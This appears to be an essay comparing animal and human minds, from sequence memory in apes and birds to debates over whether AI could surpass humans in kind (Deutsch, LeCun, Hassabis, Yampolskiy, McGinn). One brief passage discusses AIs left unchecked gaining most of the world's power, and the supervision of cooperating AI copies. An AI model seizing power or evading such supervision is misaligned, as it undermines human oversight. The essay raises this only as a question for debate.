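An animal that remembers the order of sounds has far more to learn. If it can recognise 100 different sounds and pays attention only to the latest one, it has 100 situations to learn about. If it pays attention to the last two in order, it has 10,000, and with three it has a million. Most of these will never occur, but the animal doesn't know in advance which ones matter. A bird that lives a few years may do better to ignore the order.

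Lind and Jon-And think animals remember a sequence as a set of traces that fade with time. In a simple version of this model, each new item leaves a trace with a strength of 1, which halves whenever another item follows. If an item appears twice, its traces are added together. This is enough to explain an experiment in which zebra finches learned to respond to ABA and BAB but not to sequences such as AAB and BBA. To test whether the birds had learned the rule that a sequence should begin and end with the same sound, the experimenters tried longer sequences.

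| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | What the birds did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 1.25 | 0.5 | learned to respond |
| BBA | 1 | 0.75 | learned not to respond |
| ABBA (new) | 1.125 | 0.75 | mostly didn't respond |
| BAB | 0.5 | 1.25 | learned to respond |
| AAB | 0.75 | 1 | learned not to respond |
| ABAB (new) | 0.625 | 1.25 | responded more |

A bird that knew the rule would have responded to ABBA and ignored ABAB, but the finches did the opposite. Their behaviour makes sense if they were comparing traces, because ABBA leaves traces closer to those of BBA than to those of ABA, and ABAB leaves traces closer to those of BAB than to those of AAB.

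In *Memory for stimulus sequences* (2017), Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. The animals regularly confused a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, or with two greens, sometimes even after thousands of trials.

Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) gave the task to four bonobos in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, because nobody had properly tested great apes on it. A screen showed blue then yellow, or another combination of the two colours. One button earned a treat after blue then yellow, and the other button earned one after any other combination. Two of the bonobos had the colours swapped. None of the bonobos learned the difference, despite having at least 2,300 trials each. Five students who got almost no instructions learned it nearly at once.

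If humans store the order of events and other animals store only fading traces, their memories differ in kind. This would be a small difference in the makeup of memory with very large effects. But it may not be a sharp difference, because fading traces contain some information about order. The item with the stronger trace probably came later, so an animal with very accurate traces could behave much like one that remembered the order.

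Critics also doubt that the bonobos' failure had much to do with memory. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, point out that the colours had no natural connection to the reward, and that the bonobos had no cue to treat two coloured screens as a sequence. They designed a task in which the order had a physical effect. An experimenter dropped two things into an upright tube that the animal couldn't see into. If a ball of paper towel went in first and a treat second, the towel kept the treat from falling through into a box below. The animal could then get the treat by pointing to the tube. After any other sequence, it did better to point to a box with a smaller reward.

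Nearly all the monkeys failed during training. None of the 13 chimpanzees passed the final test within the planned 300 trials, though one, Masindi, passed after 324. Some chimpanzees took a version in which the treat came from a separate box, which made the order arbitrary, but none of them finished the test. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the physical connection had helped chimpanzees remember the order.

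Reindl and colleagues nevertheless concluded that earlier tests had probably underestimated animals. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, because the apes found even this version very hard and people learned it much faster. One success after 324 trials is little evidence either way, though it would be unwise to say that no ape could ever learn such a task.

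Others think the theory claims too much, even if animals are bad at remembering order. Lind and Jon-And argue that an animal can't imagine a series of future events without an accurate memory for sequences. *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025) replies that overwhelming evidence shows birds and mammals do simulate future events, for example with mental maps that predict what lies ahead. If so, an animal can plan a route even if it has a poor memory for sequences of flashing lights.

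### Failing a test

When the order had no physical connection to the reward, children in the tube experiment found the task difficult until the age of 10 or 11. Children half that age speak in sentences, so they can certainly tell "the dog bit the cat" from "the cat bit the dog". The children in the experiment must have been able to remember the order of two events, so something else about the task made it difficult.

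Psychologists distinguish competence, what a mind can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. An ape may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because it is bored, distracted by the food or unable to tell what the experimenter wants. A person who didn't understand the task could ask. Reindl and colleagues admit that their own task required self-control as well as memory, which may have made the apes perform worse.

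An animal may also lack useful experience. In *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken*, apes had to work out whether a partly hidden breadstick was in one piece by watching how its visible ends moved. Only one of 12 passed the first experiment, and a few more passed after the researchers changed the procedure slightly. At that stage, the researchers couldn't tell whether the apes had begun to reason about the breadsticks or had just picked up a trick. They suggested that the apes might first need to learn how breadsticks behave.

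Failure on one test is weak evidence of inability. The evidence becomes stronger if animals keep failing when researchers change the materials, the reward and the amount of training. Penn and colleagues think that research on relational reasoning has reached this point and provides evidence that animals lack the ability. Their argument is reasonable, but it needs a wide range of good tests, and many of those they discuss used very few apes.

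Success can mislead too, as Sarah's analogies did. A test shows competence only when the researchers have ruled out easier ways of passing.

### Ayumu

In one famous case, humans seemed to lack an ability that a chimpanzee had. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported a memory contest between university students and chimpanzees, including a young male called Ayumu. Five numerals appeared briefly at random places on a touchscreen, and then white squares covered them. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath.

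When the numerals stayed on the screen for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students both got about 80% of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short for a person to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu still got about 80%. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared his ability to photographic memory, which some children seem to have and most lose as they grow up. Many people concluded that chimpanzees have a kind of memory that humans have lost, perhaps in exchange for language.

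But Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students hardly at all. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, the chimpanzees trained four times a week for a year, with 50 trials per session, or about 10,000 trials in all. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave comparable practice to two people, who became as accurate as Ayumu at the shortest exposure. In 2010, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two students who had practised did substantially better than Ayumu.

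Cantlon and Piantadosi also report that chimpanzees got 65% right and humans 80% on a harder version with six numerals. With five numerals, the chimpanzees were generally within the human range. Few people would have expected a chimpanzee to do this well, but the result doesn't show that chimpanzees have a form of memory that humans lack.

If nobody had let people practise the task, Ayumu's performance would still look like good evidence that chimpanzees differ from humans in kind, and to the chimpanzees' advantage. Researchers noticed the difference in practice partly because the result was so surprising. People are less likely to ask whether an ape had enough practice when it loses to a human.

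Ayumu's success doesn't count against Lind and Jon-And's claim either. All the numerals appeared at once, so he had to remember their positions, not the order in which they appeared. Lind and colleagues excluded such tasks from their study of bonobos for this reason.

### Chimpanzees and evidence

The most striking recent evidence for continuity between human and animal minds concerns how chimpanzees respond to reasons, rather than their memory. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees change their minds when they have good reason to. They ran five experiments at a sanctuary for rescued chimpanzees on Ngamba Island in Uganda, with between 15 and 23 animals in each.

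In the first experiment, a researcher hid food in one of two containers. A chimpanzee got a clue and chose a container, then got a second clue in favour of the other one and could choose again. Seeing the food through a window was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weak one. A chimpanzee should therefore switch if it heard the rattle first and then saw the food, but stay if the clues came in the opposite order.

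*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference summary, reports that 15 chimpanzees switched their choice significantly more often when their first clue was the weak one. If the order of the clues had made no difference, a result this clear would occur less than once in a thousand tries. According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025), the animals made rational choices two or three times as often as irrational ones across the experiments.

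The chimpanzees might have produced the first result by habit, going wherever they had seen food because they had learned that seeing is more reliable than hearing. So the researchers also tested how chimpanzees respond when they discover that their evidence was bad. After a chimpanzee had chosen a container because it rattled, the experimenter took out a stone. The stone explained the rattle but didn't show that the food was in the other container. In a comparison condition, the experimenter took out a leaf, which couldn't have made the noise. In a visual version, the food that the chimpanzee had seen through blurry glass turned out to be a picture of an apple. The 22 chimpanzees switched containers significantly more often when they learned that the clue was misleading, whether they had seen it or heard it.

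In ThePrint's *AI thinks it's smart. Chimps may beg to differ*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, who has run somewhat similar experiments with preschool children, says the chimpanzees' behaviour goes beyond ordinary learning. Many animals learn from experience, but these chimpanzees weighed new evidence against evidence they remembered. Gopnik thinks this takes metacognition, the ability to judge what one knows and doesn't know.

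In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose one of two cups, then offered to swap it for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they hadn't seen where the food went, which suggests they knew when they were guessing.

It is less clear that chimpanzees think about reasons as people do. A chimpanzee could have a level of confidence in each container and pick the one it is more confident in. The stone would lower its confidence in the first container, so it would switch. It would then be comparing two amounts, much as the baboons may have compared two amounts of variety. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection.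 Christopher Krupenye, who wasn't involved, agrees that the chimpanzees show a complex awareness, but is unsure what form their thoughts take, which might be mostly pictures.

The result is still awkward for Penn and colleagues, because the chimpanzees treated the stone differently from the leaf and so seem to have understood what could make a closed container rattle. Penn and colleagues could reply that a hidden stone, unlike a force or a belief, is something an animal might have seen, and that the chimpanzees may have learned from experience that stones rattle and leaves don't. That is possible, but the special human ability they propose would then explain less.

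Hanna Schleihauf, who led the study, thinks the main difference may be social, since humans give and ask for reasons. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment that supports this. Chimpanzees and five-year-old children chose the larger of two rewards in boxes, then saw them again through lenses that could make the other one look larger. Both groups often checked by looking into the boxes from above. But when a partner pointed to the other reward, the children checked and the chimpanzees ignored the pointing.

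*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports a newer experiment that found more interest in what others know. In the experiment, 22 chimpanzees made a choice and then watched a competitor make the opposite one. They could see whether the competitor had looked at any evidence, but not what the evidence was. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. The effect was only just statistically significant, and the comparison varied the chimpanzees' own evidence as well as the competitor's. A chimpanzee with no evidence has less reason to stick to its choice, whatever the competitor knows. Even if later experiments confirm the result, the chimpanzees could only watch the competitor choose, whereas a child could also ask the reason for the choice.

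## Whether the step from ape to human could happen again

A chimpanzee can weigh evidence about where food is, but nobody expects one to learn quantum theory, however patient its teacher. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that humans may face the same problem at a higher level, with "aspects of reality that are beyond the capacity of our brains". The physicist David Deutsch quotes this remark in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* in order to reject it, and *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, reproduces his reply. Rees was thinking of life elsewhere in the universe, but people say the same about AI. Their argument runs roughly like this:

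1. Humans can do things that apes could never do, with any amount of time or teaching.
2. An AI could exceed humans as humans exceed apes.
3. So an AI could do things that humans could never do.

Some might argue that a far more capable AI would differ from us in kind because it would be to humans as humans are to apes. Whether this follows depends on what "as" means. If it means "by as much", the conclusion doesn't follow. Heating water from 90 °C to 110 °C turns it into steam, but heating it by another 20 degrees only makes the steam hotter. If "as" means "in the same way", the conclusion does follow, but only because the premise already assumes that the AI would have an ability we lack altogether. Anyone who uses the analogy therefore needs a separate reason to expect another step like the one from ape to human.

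Hardly anyone denies that humans can do things apes never could, though several critics attribute this more to culture than to brains. Most of the criticism concerns the claim that an AI could exceed us in the same way. The writer Magnus Vinding thinks the step humans took can't be repeated, while DragonGod and Deutsch think there is no higher level to reach. Others accept that a second step is possible but think one pair of species is too little evidence to predict it.

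### From zero to one

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the main differences between chimpanzees and modern humans are steps from zero to one. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language, while ours lets us discuss the history of life or the limits of space travel. They also have no cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones learned. An AI could have a richer language or more accumulated knowledge, but it couldn't repeat the step from having none to having some. Similarly, biologists could discover evolution by natural selection only once, and Vinding expects later refinements of biology to matter less.

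Vinding also points out that these steps didn't happen when our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Early humans probably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as we do, but nobody around them could teach it. So most of the difference between a chimpanzee's life and a modern person's built up over thousands of years of culture, through exchanges between many brains. If that is right, we shouldn't expect one improved brain, human or artificial, to produce a similar jump by itself.

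The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, argues against the idea that machines would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, but humans can think abstractly and have whole sciences of how minds work. The writer Ramez Naam gives the example of a Matrioshka brain, an imaginary computer built around a star. We can already calculate how much computing it could do before the star died and how long its messages to another star would take, whereas no chimpanzee knows anything comparable about a university.

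Naam's calculations show that we wouldn't be as ignorant of a superintelligence as chimpanzees are of us. But they cover only the machine's size and speed, and we could work those out without being able to understand what it is thinking.

Vinding's claim that nobody can repeat the step is also weaker than it sounds. Language can be invented only once, but some other ability could still appear for the first time. Before language evolved, an observer might have correctly noted that earlier great steps, such as eyes, memory and tool use, could not happen again, but would have been wrong to conclude that nothing as important was coming. Similarly, physicists in 1890 could predict the movements of the planets extremely well but had no idea that quantum theory was about to change their subject.

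Culture can't be the whole explanation either, because a mind has to be able to absorb it. The bonobo that grew up with a symbol keyboard was surrounded by culture but gained far less from it than the child did.

The comment under *How Smart Are Humans?* that humans are as stupid as they could be while still taking over the world suggests a different reply to Vinding. Even if language did give us our lead, speech is a poor way to pass on knowledge. It is hard, for example, to train a student to the level of an unusually accomplished teacher. An AI could instead copy itself and lose almost nothing. Two AIs might even be able to merge, which would avoid the misunderstandings people have when they talk. So humans may have only a primitive version of whatever gave us our lead.

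Some arithmetic suggests how primitive speech is compared with digital copying. A large language model may consist of a trillion adjustable numbers. Reading them aloud at one per second would take about 32,000 years, but a computer can copy them in under an hour.

This is a good reason to expect AI to be much more powerful than we are, but a weaker reason to expect it to have thoughts we could not understand, since a theorem is the same whether a mind learns it in a second or over a year of lectures. Merging minds might be different, because a merged mind could compare all the parts of two bodies of knowledge at once, but nobody knows whether that would give it a new ability or just a bigger memory.

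*How Smart Are Humans?* accepts that AI systems left unchecked would end up with most of the power on earth, even if each was no cleverer than a human genius. But the source of their advantage would still matter, because if it came from having many copies, people could get useful work out of each copy while preventing the copies from working together. The commenter replied that a group of AIs far cleverer collectively than any group of people would be as hard to supervise as one very clever AI. Both views may be right, since the paper's plan is to stop such a group from forming.

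### Leopards and ants

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay, objects that the analogy with chimpanzees and humans relies on a single case. Chimpanzees also live alongside leopards and lions. They are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees haven't reshaped the forest to prevent it. The essay's author knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls the rest. Humans seem to have crossed a divide that matters more than being a bit cleverer. There may be another divide between us and a superintelligence, but the author sees no reason to be, say, 90% confident that there is.

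The leopards are evidence about power. We have slightly more evidence about what minds can learn, because we can include simpler animals. No ant could learn what a stone implies about a rattling container, and no chimpanzee could learn algebra. That makes at least two steps, which is some reason to expect a third. It is weak evidence, though, because we don't know how many steps there are.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans, so that humans do what ants want. In one story, humans get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside ant colonies. The ants can't object to the farms because they can't understand what a farm is. In another, humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead a sick ant away from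 its nest, but they can't use an antifungal drug, so a fungus destroys the colonies. In a third, a council of humans debates what ants would want if they could understand physics, and the council's engineers send some ants off at close to the speed of light.

The stories assume a difference in kind and explore its consequences, so they aren't evidence that there would be one. Conitzer considers the opposite view, that a superintelligence wouldn't get much further than a talented person could with a lifetime of study. One reason would be that human intelligence is already close to a peak, which Conitzer finds implausible because humans appeared so recently. A more plausible reason is that language and culture let people keep extending what they understand. But that is enough to support the view only if nothing significant is beyond what people can learn, and Conitzer doesn't see how anyone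 could be confident of this.

Conitzer's one piece of evidence against it is quantum physics, which people still don't understand intuitively a century after its discovery. This is weak evidence, because physicists use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions and students learn it every year. They can't picture what it describes, but mathematicians can't picture a five-dimensional space either. The continuing disagreement among physicists about what the theory says the world is like is more worrying, but we can't tell whether a better mind would settle the question, or whether people will settle it next century.

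### A staircase with a top

DragonGod and Deutsch think that humans are already on the top step. An example from computer science shows how a series of steps in ability can end. The ten-state machine that couldn't check whether a row of a's was as long as a row of b's could do so once it had a counter. With one counter, it still can't check in a single reading that a row of a's, a row of b's and a row of c's are all equally long. A second counter makes this possible, so the same sort of step can happen twice. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proved that a machine with two unlimited counters can, given enough time, carry out any computation that any computer can. A third counter may therefore save time, but it doesn't make any new task possible.

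Computer scientists call a machine of this sort universal. Alan Turing described the first one in 1936, on paper, and an ordinary laptop is universal too, except that its memory is limited. DragonGod thinks that minds made a similar jump somewhere between honeybees and humans, and that "there's nowhere higher to jump to". The argument, which combines DragonGod's version with Deutsch's, goes like this:

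1. With aids such as pen and paper, a human can compute anything that is computable.
2. Understanding something is a kind of computation.
3. So with aids, a human can understand anything that any mind can understand.

If this is right, a superintelligence would be ahead of us only in speed, memory and reliability.

In a second post, DragonGod clarified that the claim is about human civilisation, not any one scientist, and about useful problems in the real world. DragonGod thinks a superintelligence might solve in a reasonable time problems that would take people centuries, but can't think of any that people would fail to solve before the universe ends. Chimpanzees, by contrast, would never solve most problems in physics unless they evolved into something else.

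The argument deserves to be taken seriously because humans can learn such a wide range of things. Evolution shaped our brains for hunting and gathering, yet people with the same sort of brain discovered quantum theory. That would be very surprising if our abilities were narrowly tied to what our ancestors needed.

### Brains as hardware

In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that our brains can run any program, limited only by speed and memory, and that we can remove those limits by adding hardware. In the book, he quotes Einstein's remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

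Deutsch argues that even if some concepts need special circuits that humans don't have, a person could still grasp them with the help of a device. Such a circuit would itself be a computer, so engineers could build a device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain.

That may be true, but it doesn't refute Rees. A person with the device has an altered brain, and a thought that people could reach only by altering their brains is inaccessible in kind. Deutsch also thinks that someone could in principle give an ape a fully human mind by changing its neurons. By that standard, quantum theory isn't beyond apes either. Deutsch's reasoning about hardware can't remove the difference between us and a superintelligence without also removing the one between apes and us.

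DragonGod argues that people can learn to work as universal computers, and in fact invented the idea, whereas you can't teach an ant to work as one. An ant's brain might also be a universal computer if you could program it, but that would make the ant universal as hardware, not as a learner.

This is a good answer, but it gives up the strongest part of the argument. Turing proved that a universal machine is possible, but as one respondent pointed out, nobody has proved that human learning is universal. DragonGod also admits to having no rigorous definition of the idea. The case for universal learning is that people have learned a great deal so far.

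Another respondent asked what a human would observe if some things were beyond human understanding. We would probably see problems that stayed unsolved, but we also see that when a problem is merely difficult, so it's hard to know what evidence of such a limit would look like. DragonGod distrusts this line of thought and argues that, since human languages can express anything, we should at least be able to describe the problems we can't solve. But we might describe a problem well and still be unable to follow its solution.

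### Where universality would begin

If humans are universal learners, it isn't clear which humans this includes. One person who replied to DragonGod said they knew people who would never understand decimal points, however long they studied. Another asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 was a universal learner, or someone with an IQ of 80 or 90. They wanted to know why ten more points would turn someone into a universal learner at one place on the scale but only help people learn faster everywhere else.

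Patel similarly asked Deutsch whether American adults at the lowest level of literacy could come up with the theory of quantum computing, which Deutsch founded. Patel cited a survey that put 21–24% of American adults at this level, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said the problem is too common to be caused by their hardware, except in cases of brain damage. He compared them to a man who says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. In his view, they in effect belong to a different culture, and could learn quantum computing if they first learned a good deal else about ours.

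Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that something inborn matters a great deal. Deutsch replied that parents might unknowingly treat children who look alike in similar ways, perhaps at an age nobody has thought to study. That's possible, but it's hard to test when both the cause and its timing are unknown. Deutsch's best point is that the survey measured what people could do on the day, and some of those who failed would have succeeded after a year of good teaching. The twin correlation doesn't contradict this, because it doesn't show whether the lower-scoring pairs would learn slowly or never.

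A defender of universality could also say that only some people need to have it, because a thought is open to humans as long as somebody can follow it. DragonGod's second post takes this position by referring to civilisation as a whole.

But if some healthy people could never learn calculus, fairly small differences between brains would be enough to prevent someone from understanding an idea. It would then be a strange coincidence if the cleverest humans were just clever enough to understand everything. A respondent argued that either a sharp line separates universal learners from other humans, and somebody should be able to say where it is, or universality is a matter of degree, and a machine could have more of it.

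The same respondent invented a test. A being far more intelligent than us puts you in a simulated universe with eternal youth, unlimited resources and everything humans have ever written. You may summon companions, as long as none is cleverer than you. The way out isn't hidden, and a superintelligence would find it after trying a few thousand options that seemed obvious to it. The test is whether you would ever get out.

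Someone replied that they and their descendants would keep having children until random mutation produced a person clever enough to solve the problem. But this plan relies on a better brain, which universal learners aren't supposed to need.

### Sixty-four discs

Even a universal machine can't finish every task it can start. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. You have to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least seven moves with three discs, and at least 2ⁿ − 1 with n discs. For 64 discs that is 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 moves. At one move per second, you would need about 585 billion years, roughly 42 times the age of the universe. A machine that made a billion moves per second would need about 585 years.

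So "given enough time" sometimes means more time than there will ever be. Deutsch accepts this, and gives the example of a travelling salesman with so many cities to visit that finding the shortest route could take longer than the age of the universe. Like the puzzle made up of yes-or-no choices, such tasks show only a difference of degree between us and faster machines.

We nevertheless understand the 64-disc puzzle completely. To move the whole stack, you move the top 63 discs out of the way, move the largest, and put the 63 back on top of it. Moving 63 works the same way, and so on down to one. We can also work out which disc moves at any point without making any moves. You halve the number of the move until it becomes odd, count the halvings and add one, which gives the disc's position counting from the smallest. A trillion becomes odd after 12 halvings, so the trillionth move shifts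 the 13th-smallest disc.

People can also carry out a computation without understanding it, as Bostrom's poodles would. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book suggests that a child in kindergarten could learn the rules computers use to combine "true" and "false", and could then perform any computation, given enough paper. But a child who forgot a step couldn't work it out again, and might not notice that it was missing.

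The universality argument has a gap. Even if understanding is a kind of computation that a person could carry out with pen and paper, doing so wouldn't necessarily make the person understand. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. If anything in that room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person and book. Likewise, someone who worked through a superintelligence's thoughts on paper for a million years might play roughly the same role in those thoughts as a nerve cell plays in ours.

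One respondent to DragonGod thinks people reach difficult ideas by grouping their parts, the way a baker treats butter, sugar and egg as a single step. Grouping is much closer than following rules to what we normally mean by understanding. But it works only if it leaves few enough parts to fit in a human mind, and nobody has shown that it does for every important idea.

One of Deutsch's defenders in the discussion points out that he doesn't confuse computing with understanding. Deutsch argues separately that if humans could not understand something for reasons that no extra computing power could fix, the world would not be explicable. Believing that, he says, would be like believing in the supernatural, and we might as well have kept the Greek myths.

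This argument is hard to accept. Ants can't learn algebra, but that doesn't make algebra supernatural. If superintelligences could explain something to each other but not to us, the world would still be explicable. Deutsch is right that "it's beyond human understanding" is a bad explanation, because people could say it about anything. That is a reason to keep trying to explain things, but it isn't evidence that we will always succeed, and philosophers such as Colin McGinn and Thomas Nagel have argued that we may not.

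Deutsch also expected AI to arrive in a jump from something much less powerful, because he thinks the ability to explain things comes all at once or not at all. He dismissed better imitation of humans as a path to AI. Since then, language models have improved step by step and can now do original mathematics. Deutsch could say that they still aren't universal explainers. In that case, a system can make discoveries without being a universal explainer, so our own discoveries are weaker evidence that we are universal explainers.

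### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He called people's belief that they are general "simply an illusion". His example was chess, at which "we suck" and machines are far better, because people lack the speed and memory to search through the possible moves.

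Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, but Hassabis thought a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains as "approximate Turing Machines" and found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

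LeCun and three colleagues replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They think humans have neither universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, which covers every computable environment, nor general intelligence in Hassabis's sense, which is the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. Even if brains are approximately universal machines, which they doubt, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They say we don't notice the rest because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

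Humans can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Suppose a rule takes the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and gives a yes or no. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. But almost all of these rules have no pattern, so even a superintelligence could learn one only by memorising the whole table of 1,024 results. How we compare with a machine therefore depends much more on how many problems have a pattern that it could find and we couldn't than on how many problems we can't handle.

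LeCun's explanation of chess also supports Hassabis's position. If people are bad at chess because they can't search fast enough or remember enough, the machine has more of the same abilities, so the gap is one of degree.

The size of the gap is harder to judge. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, probably the best human player ever, isn't objectively good at chess, because it is easy to write a program that beats him. Vinding uses chess to argue that the human range is wide. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, a beginner starts at about 300, Carlsen reached 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3,600, only about 700 points above Carlsen. Computers needed about four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997.

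Those 700 points mean that Carlsen would score less than 2% against a perfect player, so "only" may understate the gap. Chess is also unusual in limiting how far ahead anyone can get, because a strong opponent may still draw against a player who never makes a mistake. We know of no such limit in science, so the gap between Carlsen and a perfect player is a poor guide to the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

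LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that people are limited in practice and that every finite learner has to specialise. Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory, while LeCun is talking about what brains do with the time and memory they have. Hassabis's subject is the relevant one for DragonGod's question. But both he and DragonGod infer universal learning from universal computing, and neither offers a proof that one follows from the other.

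### Shuffled eyes

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, takes the opposite view from DragonGod but uses almost the same definition. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, he calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He argues that humans fail this test because there are tasks that no human can learn. His examples include estimating what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice, recovering a password from the sound of typing, and telling from a picture of the retina whether a person smokes. Narrow AI systems could already do all of these to some extent in 2020.

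Yampolskiy and DragonGod differ mainly on how much help to allow people. Yampolskiy allows no computers, or at most simple calculators, and suggests that a task is beyond us if learning it would take more than 120 years, a generous estimate of a human lifetime. DragonGod allows computers and as many centuries as civilisation lasts. A task that needs 500 years of practice is therefore impossible by Yampolskiy's standard but only slow by DragonGod's. A machine may also find some signs of smoking in the retina that doctors could learn to see if somebody pointed them out.

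Some of the evidence in Yampolskiy's paper comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. People are quite good at finding a short route through a set of cities on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule, which is to always go next to the farthest unvisited city. Evolution probably gave us this blind spot, since our ancestors had little reason to look for the longest route. But anyone can learn the rule in a minute and then do as well as it does, so a little teaching is enough to overcome this apparent limit of the human mind.

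LeCun's best example, which Yampolskiy quotes, describes a limit that would be much harder to overcome by teaching. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them in a newborn baby and reconnected them through a device that always shuffled the signals in the same way. All the information would still reach the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene would no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual part of the brain is built to combine signals from neighbouring fibres. An artificial network in which every input connects to every unit in the next layer wouldn't have this problem. Its design doesn't depend on which inputs are neighbours, so it can learn equally well from pictures shuffled this way.

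Nobody has done the experiment, and nobody should. If LeCun is right, a machine could learn to see through shuffled nerves, but a human couldn't, even with unlimited practice. Humans would then not be universal learners in Yampolskiy's sense. This limit wouldn't put any fact about the scene beyond human understanding, though, because an engineer who measured how the device worked could program a computer to put the picture back in order, and anyone with normal eyes could then look at it.

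Yampolskiy draws a much bigger conclusion from his definitions, that the change from human-level AI to superintelligence must be sudden. He reasons that AGI can learn anything learnable, so it is the same thing as superintelligence. But a definition can't determine how fast engineers will build something. A system could gradually learn what humans can't and qualify as AGI only at the end. He also suggests that a machine combining all the abilities of the narrow systems of 2020 would already have outperformed any single person, though perhaps not humanity as a whole, on average across all possible problems. But that average includes a vast number of problems that nobody will ever want to solve.

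## Whether some thoughts are closed to human minds

If the universality argument fails, there may be thoughts that people could never have, however long they lived. The philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Closure can differ between species, so monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and humans may be able to grasp more still. A mind can also be closed to things that are real. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't form the concept of an electron.

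Others had similar ideas before McGinn. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that a mind's structure limits what it can know.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) set out what a claim of cognitive closure requires. The obstacle must lie in the human mind. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because an alien in our position would do no better. The obstacle must also be one of principle, which rules out a lack of time or money. And it must be complete, so that people could never arrive at the true theory.

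McGinn adds that closure can be relative or absolute. Armadillos can't do arithmetic but we can, so arithmetic is only relatively closed. A problem is absolutely closed if no possible mind, whether ours or a superintelligence's, could solve it.

### McGinn's example

McGinn thought he had found a problem that is closed to us, namely how the brain produces consciousness. He didn't think the answer was supernatural. Some ordinary property of the brain must explain why we have experiences, but in his view we can't form a concept of it. He argues roughly as follows:

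1. Looking inward tells us what our experiences are like, but not how they depend on the brain.
2. Looking at the brain shows us things arranged in space, and no arrangement in space seems able to explain an experience.
3. When scientists invent concepts for things they can't observe, they extend concepts of things they can. A molecule, for example, is roughly a very small object.
4. So however far scientists extend what they observe in the brain, they will get only more things of the same sort.

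McGinn thinks greater intelligence wouldn't help. Our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still be stumped if they formed their concepts in the same two ways. This is clearly a claim of closure in kind, but it may not separate us from a superintelligence, because McGinn would not be surprised if the problem were closed to every possible mind.

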